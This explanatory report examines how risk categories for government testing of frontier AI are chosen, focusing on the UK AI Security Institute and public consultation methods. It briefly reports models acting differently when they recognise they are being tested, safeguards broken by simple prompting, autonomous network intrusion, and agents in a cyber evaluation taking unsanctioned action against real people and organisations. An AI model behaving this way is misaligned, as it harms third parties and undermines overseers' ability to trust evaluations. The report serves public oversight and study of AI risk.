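# Public input into which risks governments test frontier AI for, and into its release

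## Who chooses the tests and who decides on release

Public input into AI testing means asking people outside AI companies and government offices which dangers the most powerful AI systems should be tested for, and whether and how companies should release those systems. Britain founded the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI in November 2023. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons, describes the body's main job as testing new models before and after their release. Other governments have since set up their own testing bodies or rules. All of them work from a list of dangers that someone has to write. Governments and researchers have sometimes asked the public for its view, using methods that differ greatly in how much power they give the public.

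A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. Evaluators base their tests on risk categories, classes of harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system.

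Different bodies choose different risk categories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on people and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of the safeguards around a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead uses malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, including jobs. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Because that was a decision about scope, it is very little evidence of how serious the omitted harms are.

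### What a test can show

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test in the cyber category. The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, then had AI models try to break into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run.

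A model can now break into a hardened network on its own, through weaknesses that the institute's staff did not plant. But the model ran with its cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that anyone with the public version could do the same to a real company. A cyber test also cannot measure the dangers of biological weapons or manipulation, and any danger left off the list goes unmeasured.

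A model's failure to show a capability in a test is harder to interpret than a success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that many safety arguments assume a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in testing. There are good reasons to doubt this. The AI Security Institute has found that letting a model use more computing power during a test changes the capability measured. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and they warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside testers to certify any system as "safe".

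### Three decisions

People still have to decide what to do about a test result. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That is a sensible use of a test, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI should sell the model. Discussions of "AI safety testing" tend to combine three decisions that different people can make on different grounds.

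Developers choose which risks their own tests cover, and they tend to choose similar ones, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A government institute chooses the risks for its tests, usually relying on its staff's judgment of which risks could cause the worst harm.

Another question is how much risk is acceptable, and testing cannot answer it. In some other dangerous industries, the state sets a numerical limit. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and notes that the regulator sets the limit in aviation. Frontier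 AI developers set their own limits, mostly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger some response from the company.

A capability threshold is a rough stand-in for risk. It often leaves out outside factors such as who is likely to attack, and it works badly for some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, which may never show up in a test of what a model can do. Companies also disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that some treat it as a reason to stop development or withhold the model, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's judgment of acceptable risk before release.

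The release decision covers whether, when, to whom and in what form a company makes a model available. The company may start with a small group of customers, or run the model on its own servers for paying users. It may also publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, which is known as releasing open weights and cannot be undone. The developer normally decides, though governments have at times intervened.

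OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows that one company can write the risk threshold, rate its own model against it and choose the remedy. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, and that the company delayed public access and added containment measures before putting it on sale. OpenAI also described safeguards it had designed, including more cautious refusals for users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

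For each unsolved problem in their survey, Ziosi and colleagues list who should work on it. They include community groups at the planning stage and affected members of the public for the problem of defining acceptable risk. For the problems about release, they list developers, researchers, standards bodies, regulators and outside testers, but nobody from the general public. Public influence over what to test for therefore need not extend to release.

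### Ways of asking

Six methods come up repeatedly when governments or researchers want to know what the public thinks.

| Method | How it works | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A government body asks for facts and views before any draft exists | Anyone who responds to the notice |
| Public comment | A government body publishes a draft or a question and accepts written views for a set period | Anyone who writes in |
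| Invited stakeholder meeting | Officials choose people or organisations and hear their views | Invitees only |
| Survey | Researchers put the same questions to a sample of people | Those in the sample |
| Citizens' assembly | Members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations | A group chosen by lot to reflect the population |
| Binding vote | Voters choose between options, and the law obliges the authorities to carry out the result | Everyone with a vote |

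The more open processes in this table do not give participants more power. For example, anyone can respond to a public comment notice, but the agency can use or ignore the responses as it likes.

### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way of ranking such methods comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. She drew on her time as an adviser to Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods.

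Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because participants may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power starts with partnership, in which citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions. With delegated power, citizens hold the dominant say over a programme, and with citizen control, they run it.

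Her example of partnership is Philadelphia, where a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. In New Haven, her example of delegated power, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats and the power to prepare the whole plan. No Model City reached the top rung, because city councils kept final approval.

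Arnstein harshly criticized consultation on its own because it gives no assurance that anyone will act on the answers. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. She wrote that most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. A survey about AI can go wrong in the same way if its designers supply the list of risks and leave out the option of not building the system.

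Arnstein may have been too hard on consultation. Her article describes planners in Denver who assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the expensive local stores gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the city dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* argues that consultation is often a formal, legally recognised way for citizens to hold governments to account. Delib works in public participation, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is fair because a consultation backed by a legal duty differs from an informal request for suggestions. Arnstein also acknowledged that a ladder of real-world participation might have 150 rungs.

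She also listed arguments against community control, including that it costs more, is less efficient and conflicts with professional standards. The need for expertise is a more serious objection in AI testing than it was in neighbourhood planning. The AI Security Institute says that detailed work on how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. People at a public meeting could not design a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons, but they could decide whether there should be one, or how much of that risk people should have to live with.

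Writers on AI have already applied Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI systems on the informing or consultation rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the tokenistic middle rungs when they create no enforceable right of influence. By the same standard, a request for information is consultation, and a citizens' assembly whose advice ministers may ignore is placation. A binding vote ranks much higher, unless someone else has already chosen the options on the ballot.

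### Control of the agenda

The political scientist Robert Dahl treated that problem as central to democracy. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) gives five criteria for a democratic process. Members must have equal chances to make their views known, equal votes, and equal opportunities to learn about the alternatives. All or nearly all adults must have these rights. Members must also control the agenda, which Dahl defines as having the "exclusive opportunity to decide how and, if they choose, what matters" go on it.

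He illustrates the need for the agenda criterion with an imaginary association. Its richest members want to prevail whatever the majority thinks, but they cannot get extra votes. So they propose a constitution that provides for free discussion, good information and equal voting, but lets members vote only on matters that an executive committee has put forward. Only the largest property holders may sit on the committee. Every vote would be fair, but the committee would never put forward a proposal that threatened the rich.

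E. E. Schattschneider also made this point, and Carpenter (2023) quotes him in *Agenda Democracy* as saying that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Carpenter expects agendas to be tightly controlled even in working democracies, and Dahl concedes that no state has ever fully met his criteria. The criteria are a standard for comparison, and a consultation that falls short of them may still be worth holding.

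Arnstein asked who holds the power to decide, and Dahl asked who chooses what there is to decide about. Popular control of frontier AI means the public has the power, by vote or through representatives it can remove, both to set the question and to make a decision that binds developers. Arnstein might have objected to including representatives, since she sympathised with the complaint that New York's elected bodies had neglected the 450,000 people of Bedford-Stuyvesant for years. Still, voters can remove a parliament, which makes it answerable to them in a way that a testing institute or a company board is not.

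### Four questions for any consultation

The definition gives four questions to ask whenever a government, company or research group invites the public's views on AI testing or release.

Governments will get different lists of risks depending on whether they publish a notice that anyone in the world can answer, invite experts to a meeting, or ask a random sample of adults.

A consultation may not allow "do not build it" or "do not release it" as an answer. The same problem arises with Dahl's executive committee. A body that asks how best to test for a danger, even sincerely, assumes that the model will be built and sold. Respondents can still write in an objection, even if the question doesn't ask for one.

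The body may have no obligation to do anything with the public's answers, which is the kind of consultation Arnstein criticized. Or it may have to publish them, explain in writing why it rejected them, or adopt the result. Each further duty makes the answers harder to ignore.

A government body can change its testing plans in response to public input and still have no authority over the companies whose models it tests. According to Rough, the British government has not introduced the binding rules on frontier developers that the Labour Party promised in 2024. Even if the whole British electorate voted on the UK institute's risk categories and the institute adopted the result, the vote would change what the institute tests for but would not give anyone in Britain the power to stop a release.

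## The UK institute: how its list of risks was chosen

The UK institute's list of risks has changed several times since 2023. Ministers, officials and the institute's researchers drew it up, with advice from AI companies, academics and national security agencies. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026, contains no announcement of a public consultation on which risks to test for. The institute's founders did consider wider input, and recruited two people who specialise in it.

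### The Taskforce and its advisers

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June 2023 the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By September the taskforce had a growing research group, an advisory board and several outside partners (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

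Five of the institute's first seven advisers came from AI research or national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and the other three were the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was an entrepreneur who represented the Prime Minister in preparations for that November's AI Safety Summit. Only Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, had the job of speaking about AI's uses in everyday services, and she was not a typical patient because she also chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

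The Taskforce's partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Taskforce also announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join on secondment to help develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models". They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology and that later asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted tested. The Taskforce announced no plan for them to ask the British public which of AI's social effects mattered most.

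### The founding list

In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for early testing. Tests of "dual-use capabilities" would measure how much a model could help people who want to do harm, for example through cybercrime, disinformation, the misuse of biology or chemistry, or getting hold of weapons. Tests of societal impacts would cover psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy. Evaluators would also check whether a model's safeguards could withstand determined attackers, and look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

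The department expected the list to grow. Much of it predated the institute. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later explained that a government discussion paper published before the summit had set out misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems as the main risk areas.

In the founding paper, the department also said the institute might provide tools such as "platforms to solicit collective input and participation in model training and risk assessment". It suggested a process for the public to report harms from AI systems already in use, and a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines to help assess risks. It expected the institute to seek views on its first research agenda from "a broad range of partners".

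The department did not promise any of this, and it set no date or budget for the platforms. It also did not say that the institute would use one to choose its own risk categories. The plan to ask partners about the research agenda was closer to a commitment, but the partners in the paper are companies, universities, civil society groups, security agencies and other governments. Members of the public who did not represent an organisation had no obvious way to take part.

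The department was much firmer about release. The institute would not regulate companies or certify any system as safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The department hoped that good tests would help governments and companies make better decisions.

The department described the institute's tests as "publicly accountable", but in practice that accountability is through ministers. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the department's ministers answer to Parliament. Voters can remove those ministers, but a general election is a very imprecise way to express a view about test categories.

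### Asking industry and academia

Three months later the institute said its first agenda had been "scoped and prioritised based on engagement across industry and academia". It did not mention consulting civil society or the public on the agenda. It also did not say which companies and academics it had spoken to, what it had asked them, or what they had wanted added or removed.

The institute could not avoid some contact with industry, because it needed access to the companies' models and much of the relevant expertise was inside those companies. But this gave firms a say in what the institute would test their products for, and outsiders cannot check how much difference that made. A public comment process would at least have left written submissions that anyone could compare with the final list.

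The institute gave two criteria for its initial choices. A risk had to be significant and plausible, and the institute had to have the skills to test for it, either on its own staff or through a partner. The skills criterion is sensible for a new team of about two dozen researchers, but it means a serious risk could stay off the list because the institute had not yet hired anyone who knew how to measure it. The institute acknowledged that its agenda left out other risks, and said it was surveying them and would build the capacity to work on them.

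The new agenda was broadly similar to the founding list but somewhat narrower. Work on misuse now focused on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. The institute defined societal impacts as the direct effects of AI on individuals and society, including how interacting with it affects people and what they use it for. The new definition does not name privacy, discrimination or democracy.

The institute could not test every model, so it picked those that seemed most likely to have dangerous capabilities, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. The AI Security Institute later said that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models. This is a good way to find new dangers early, but it works poorly for everyday harms, such as bad advice from a cheap older model with millions of users.

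### What happened to the work on bias

The institute had already tested for bias when it published the February 2024 agenda. In one experiment, its researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators on a newer and wider range of models. The image quality had improved, but the models still produced stereotypes. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

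A second experiment tested careers advice. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then varied their sex and their parents' occupations. They had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. One profile was of a teenager who liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, 93% of the model's recommendations were for diplomacy and only 4% were for becoming a historian. With less affluent parents, diplomacy fell to 13% and historian rose to 74%.

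This is a single example, and the institute did not name the model. But it shows that a government tester can measure a social harm with numbers as clear as those from a cyber test, so difficulty of measurement is not a good enough reason to leave bias off a list. The institute said it would expand its societal work, focusing particularly on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people know and believe.

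The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to *Our First Year*, a post by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian described this as a move from building reliable and ethical AI towards fighting crime and security threats. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse. In its review of 2025, it welcomed "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

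The institute's list of posts from the months before the change includes no request for views on it. Ministers may have consulted people privately. In July 2024 voters replaced the Conservative government that had founded the institute, and its Labour successor set the new remit. In a loose sense, then, an election changed what the institute works on, though it would be a stretch to say that voters had asked for this.

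Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) has the phrase "sharp turn" in its title. The phrase fits the institute's work on bias, but it fits societal research in general less well. Since the change of name, the institute has published studies of how AI persuades people, whether chatbots misinform voters, and how much AI raises productivity at work. None of the titles and summaries in its list of posts mentions bias or discrimination. But the summaries are short, and the one for the February 2024 post leaves out the careers experiment, so some work on bias may have continued without being mentioned in the list.

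### The current list

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares this list with the two earlier ones.

| Risk | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of dual-use capabilities | Named priority | Separate domain |
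| Chemical and biological misuse | Part of dual-use capabilities | Named priority | Part of dual-use science, with details withheld |
| Other crime | Weapons acquisition only | Not named | Separate domain |
| Loss of control | Separate area | Separate area | Separate domain |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of two areas | Part of autonomous systems | Separate domain |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not in the definition, but tests reported | Not in the six definitions |
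| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | Not named | Not in the six definitions |
| Disruption to jobs | Not named | Not named | Part of societal resilience |

The institute's agenda is broader than its new name suggests. In 2025 it added work on societal resilience, which covers overreliance on AI, unstable markets, threats to infrastructure and changes in employment. It planned to focus on settings where people encounter AI in ways they cannot necessarily control or consent to, and to gather evidence through interviews, case studies and observation. Ordinary people's experience probably counts for more here than in the rest of the institute's work, but they take part as research subjects, and the researchers decide what to ask.

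The institute says it chose these domains by looking for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Biased careers advice fits all of these criteria poorly. It is widespread, but each instance looks minor. It has little to do with national security, and older models give it too.

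These criteria are reasonable, but they include a value judgment that a small chance of a catastrophic cyberattack deserves more of a limited testing budget than a near-certain disadvantage for thousands of teenagers. Evaluators can estimate the size of both harms, but they aren't trained to weigh one against the other, and people who have been harmed by an automated decision might weigh them differently.

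According to the agenda, the list may change as the institute gathers input "from across governments, society and national security". The institute did not explain how it would gather input from society, but for several domains it said that it might add research topics after consulting subject experts, guided by government priorities. It develops its crime scenarios with the Home Office and law enforcement, and its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre.

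### The consultation record

The institute has asked outsiders for help many times, according to its posts. In September 2024 it announced an invitation-only conference on AI companies' safety frameworks and published the call for submissions it had sent to attendees. The next month it invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000, and by April 2025 it had chosen 20 recipients. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities. People with the right skills could propose a test, but the institute had already decided what kind of capabilities to test for.

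The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 with industry leaders and civil society organisations. Members discussed how to test AI agents, and the network completed its first guidance on best practice. Civil society groups can raise concerns that companies would not, but they are unelected, and they were guests at a meeting about testing methods.

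The institute has also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. Most UK respondents agreed that AI should avoid expressing emotions and should disclose that it is not human. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, a set of tests of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The short announcement does not mention the survey, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how easily a public preference can become a test. In the survey, the institute asked people how chatbots should behave, but did not ask them to choose or rank the risks it should study.

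The institute announced no formal public consultation on risk categories in these posts. Another part of government could have run one, but the institute would probably have mentioned a national consultation on its own priorities, given that it announced statistical software and grant winners. The British government knew how to run such a consultation, since it had consulted on its AI regulation white paper in 2023.

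The platforms for collective input are missing from the list too. The institute released Inspect, its software for testing language models, in 2024, and has since added programs for isolating AI agents during tests, analysing uncertain results and reading long records of what an agent did. These tools are all for people who run or study evaluations. The institute plainly had the engineers to build a participation platform, but its posts record neither a launch nor a decision to drop the idea, which seems to have lapsed.

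The institute does publish its findings, which puts the public on the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes these findings as giving the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", which suggests that publication was partly meant to reassure. The institute also uses the findings in its daily dealings with AI companies, security agencies and foreign governments.

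### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The most detailed early criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of data and AI. For *Safety first?* (2024), the institute's researchers spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. Many said that current evaluation practices were "better suited to the interests of companies than publics or regulators".

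The explanation was commercial. Staff at a large technology company have good reasons to test how well a product performs and to look for failures that would embarrass the firm, but less reason to study a harm that falls on other people and never makes the news. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that the existing methods were better suited to some kinds of risk than others, and were especially bad at assessing effects on minority communities.

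It had two further objections to testing models in a laboratory. First, a developer can change a product after the evaluators have finished, and even a small change can override a safety feature. It called this a "bait-and-switch" problem. Second, a model's safety also depends on where people use it. A test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app that another company builds on it, just as an engine test reveals little about a car with faulty brakes.

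The interviewees were talking about evaluation practice in general, much of it inside companies, so their complaint does not prove that firms skewed the UK institute's list of risks. Some influence is likely, because the institute says it consulted industry. But it has also published results that no company would have chosen. In 2024 its researchers showed that basic prompting could break a model's safeguards immediately. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

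The Ada Lovelace Institute was less worried about the list than about the UK institute's lack of power to block a release or attach conditions to one. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a drug company testing its medicines against standards it had written itself, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted a law that would let the UK institute and other regulators demand access to models and training data, and stop the release of unsafe models and products. It also wanted the UK institute to work with the regulators of particular industries on testing AI products where people use them. MPs have since made their own proposals for statutory powers.

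It was right that advice alone leaves the decision with the company, but it went too far in claiming that testing is only meaningful when a regulator can refuse approval. A test result can help hospitals or banks prepare for an attack even if nobody can stop the model's release. It also proposed stronger regulators as the remedy, but they might choose their risk categories in the same closed way. Giving the institute a veto would not by itself give the public more say over what the institute looks for.

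Access to models has remained a problem. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the pre-release access it had requested. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. Three days later the institute published its simulation results for GPT-6 Astra, so it had not lost all access to OpenAI's models. In November, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share their models.

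This dependence could also affect the choice of risks. A company that disliked a new test category could decline to hand over its next model, and the institute's staff would know that when they drew up the list. This is an inference from the arrangement, and the published record contains no example of it. A public mandate for the list would give the institute some protection, because a company would have to explain why it refused a test the public had asked for.

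### The case for leaving the list to experts

The UK institute has a strong argument for choosing risks without a public vote in some categories, where the choice requires sensitive information about attackers. The department concluded in 2023 that only governments could run tests related to national security. But the argument does not apply to bias, privacy or jobs, where the relevant facts are mostly public and the people affected may know more than the officials.

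The institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling every few months. A consultation that took a year would be out of date before it ended, which is a good reason not to consult on individual tests. Risk categories change much more slowly. Cyber misuse, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control have been on every version of the list, so the institute could consult on categories every two years or so without falling behind.

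The UK institute said in 2024 that it kept details of its methods confidential because developers could manipulate the tests if they knew them. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that a company can train a model on the questions evaluators will use. Keeping the questions secret is therefore in the public's interest. By 2025 the UK institute had gone further, saying that it could not publish the full scope of its methods or research objectives, and it withheld all details of its work on dual-use science. The public cannot comment on objectives that are kept secret. But the six domains are public, and the institute could ask people to rank them or name a missing one without revealing any test questions.

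The public also has a stake in the testing itself, because the choice of tests can expose outsiders to some risk without giving them a say. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised attack. The institute deserves credit for publishing this.

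The case for independence mainly concerns independence from companies. Opinio Juris makes the usual argument that tests inside AI companies are not enough for proper oversight, so states need credible outside evaluations. Being part of a government department helps the institute provide these, but it does not make the institute independent of ministers, who changed its remit in 2025 and whose priorities guide its research. Ministers and the companies whose goodwill it relies on already influence its list of risks. Consulting the public would add a third outside influence, and the institute could still disagree and explain why in writing.

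A better objection to public consultation is that people tend to worry about dangers they have seen, while an expert body can watch for one that has not happened yet. A public ranking in 2023 might well have put loss of control near the bottom, but by late 2026 it was the Prime Minister's main concern. This is a reason for the institute to keep the power to add risks that the public overlooks, but it does not justify removing risks that people care about without asking them.

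### From testing models to setting standards

The institute's founding list, from 2023, was mostly about what a model could do. The AI Security Institute's most recent statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (post, 12 October 2026), is about risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. The institute argued that rapid progress had overtaken several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. This extends its concern to how companies build and control models, which outsiders can rarely see.

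In 2023 the institute had no responsibility for release, and in 2026 it was still "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to work with developers and others on best practice, drawing on three years of research in partnership with industry. That best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Now is an obvious time for public comment, because a voluntary practice that developers help to write may be much harder to change once it becomes a standard.

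On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also set out four aims for an international agreement, including that developers would tell governments and the public about the risks, and that independent experts would check that developers were managing them. The announcement does not include a way for the public to comment on the standards.

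The institute had briefed Burnham on the risks in a letter, which it published the same day at his request. The institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is harder to treat the choice of acceptable risk as purely technical when the government's own experts cannot show that the methods will work.

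## What 1,000 Americans wanted tested

In June 2023, five months before Britain set up its institute, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted done to make AI safe. The founders of this non-profit soon joined the British Taskforce on secondment. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise and its results. The guiding question was which risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, the US public wanted to measure and reduce, and how.

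OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to attend a discussion with some of the participants, consider the findings and respond to them. It did not agree to adopt any of the findings, so this was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though a modest improvement on ordinary consultation because OpenAI had to respond.

The organisers built the exercise around evaluations because they wanted results someone could act on. Researchers can write a separate test for each concern, so a company or government would not have to choose between testing for bias and testing for manipulation. Little was also known at the time about how language models behaved.

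### How the voting worked

The 1,000 participants matched the US census on age, gender, income and region. The organisers told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories, but did not report how they recruited them. A sample can match the census on these traits and still differ from the public in other ways. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an extreme example from another subject. In an online poll open to anyone, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked the same question of people it had recruited at random. Nothing suggests an error that large in the 2023 exercise, but its results deserve less trust than those of a random sample.

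Participants voted on All Our Ideas, a website for "wiki surveys". Salganik and Levy proposed this method in *Wiki surveys* (2012) as a cross between a questionnaire and Wikipedia, in which respondents can add items as well as vote on them. Each participant saw two statements side by side and picked one. Every statement completed an unfinished sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that ended with "I want to make sure".

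The organisers wrote 92 statements to start the voting, such as "The language model does not pretend to be human", and worded them with possible tests in mind. Participants added 44 more that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

The software gave each statement a priority score. The organisers describe the score as based on the ratio of wins to losses, and the published figures make sense as the percentage of pairings a statement won:

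priority score = 100 × wins ÷ (wins + losses)

For example, a hypothetical statement with 40 wins and 20 losses would score 100 × 40 ÷ 60, or about 67. This would mean that voters preferred it in two-thirds of its pairings, not that 67% of Americans agreed with it. Everyone might agree with a statement that scores 30 if they thought most of the statements it was paired with mattered more.

The score also depends on luck, especially when there are few votes. With 60 votes, the margin of error on a score of 67 is about 12 points either way. With 600 votes, it is about 4. The organisers published the top five scores, which range from 67 to 63, but not the number of votes behind each, so the order within the top five may mean very little. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, while one about it being "used for disinformation" came 35th. Disinformation is false information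 that someone spreads deliberately, so it is hard to believe that people cared much less about it.

### What came top

The highest-scoring statement, with 67, was that people should "understand fully what [AI models] are and how they work". The person who wrote it added that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". Sufficient regulation came next, with 66. A call for fact-checking and for controls on hate speech, violence and harmful questions scored 64, as did a wish that people use AI to help rather than hurt. The fifth statement, with 63, was about preventing "subversive" uses and making developers more transparent.

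The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by average score. For each category, they suggested ways to check whether an AI system or company was doing well.

| Rank | Category | Statements | A check the organisers suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Review of company policies |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Studies of how users think AI works |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Review of company policies |
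| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Tests of a model's capacity for malicious use |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Tests of accuracy |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Tests for power-seeking |
| 7 | Structure of the industry | 6 | Economic assessments |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Tests for bias |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | 21 | Social science on inequality |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Checks on training data |
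| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Tests for toxicity and persuasion |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Tests for overreliance |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Mental health studies |
| 14 | Access and who is affected | 9 | Accessibility audits |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Studies of the effects of regulation |

The numbers of statements add up to 166 rather than 136, presumably because some statements belong to more than one category.

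Oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific type of risk. The organisers concluded that people cared more about how society handles AI risks than about any one danger. But the format of the vote favoured this result, because a statement calling for sufficient regulation covers many risks at once. Somebody who worries about hacking, jobs and chatbots that pretend to be human could reasonably choose that statement every time over one that covers only a single risk.

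This may also explain why participants wrote all five of the top statements. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) argues that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of just approving it. Citizens Foundation supplied the voting platform, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but if authorship had made no difference, the chance of participants' statements taking all five places would have been only about 1 in 330. However, the organisers worded their own statements to suit particular tests, while participants were free to write that AI should "help (not hurt) people", which few would vote against.

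Misuse ranked highest of the 11 types of risk. Its 19 statements covered scams, hacking, surveillance, biological weapons and false information, which overlapped heavily with what the UK institute soon began testing for. "Advanced AI", which included AI agents taking over, came third, ahead of bias and economic effects. This is some evidence that the public cared about loss of control even though it had not happened yet.

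The evidence on overreliance is weaker than it looks from the top statement, which combined two ideas. The vote cannot separate people who wanted to understand AI from those who feared depending on it. Understanding ranked second among the categories. Cognitive impact, for which the organisers suggested overreliance tests, ranked twelfth, though it contained only three statements.

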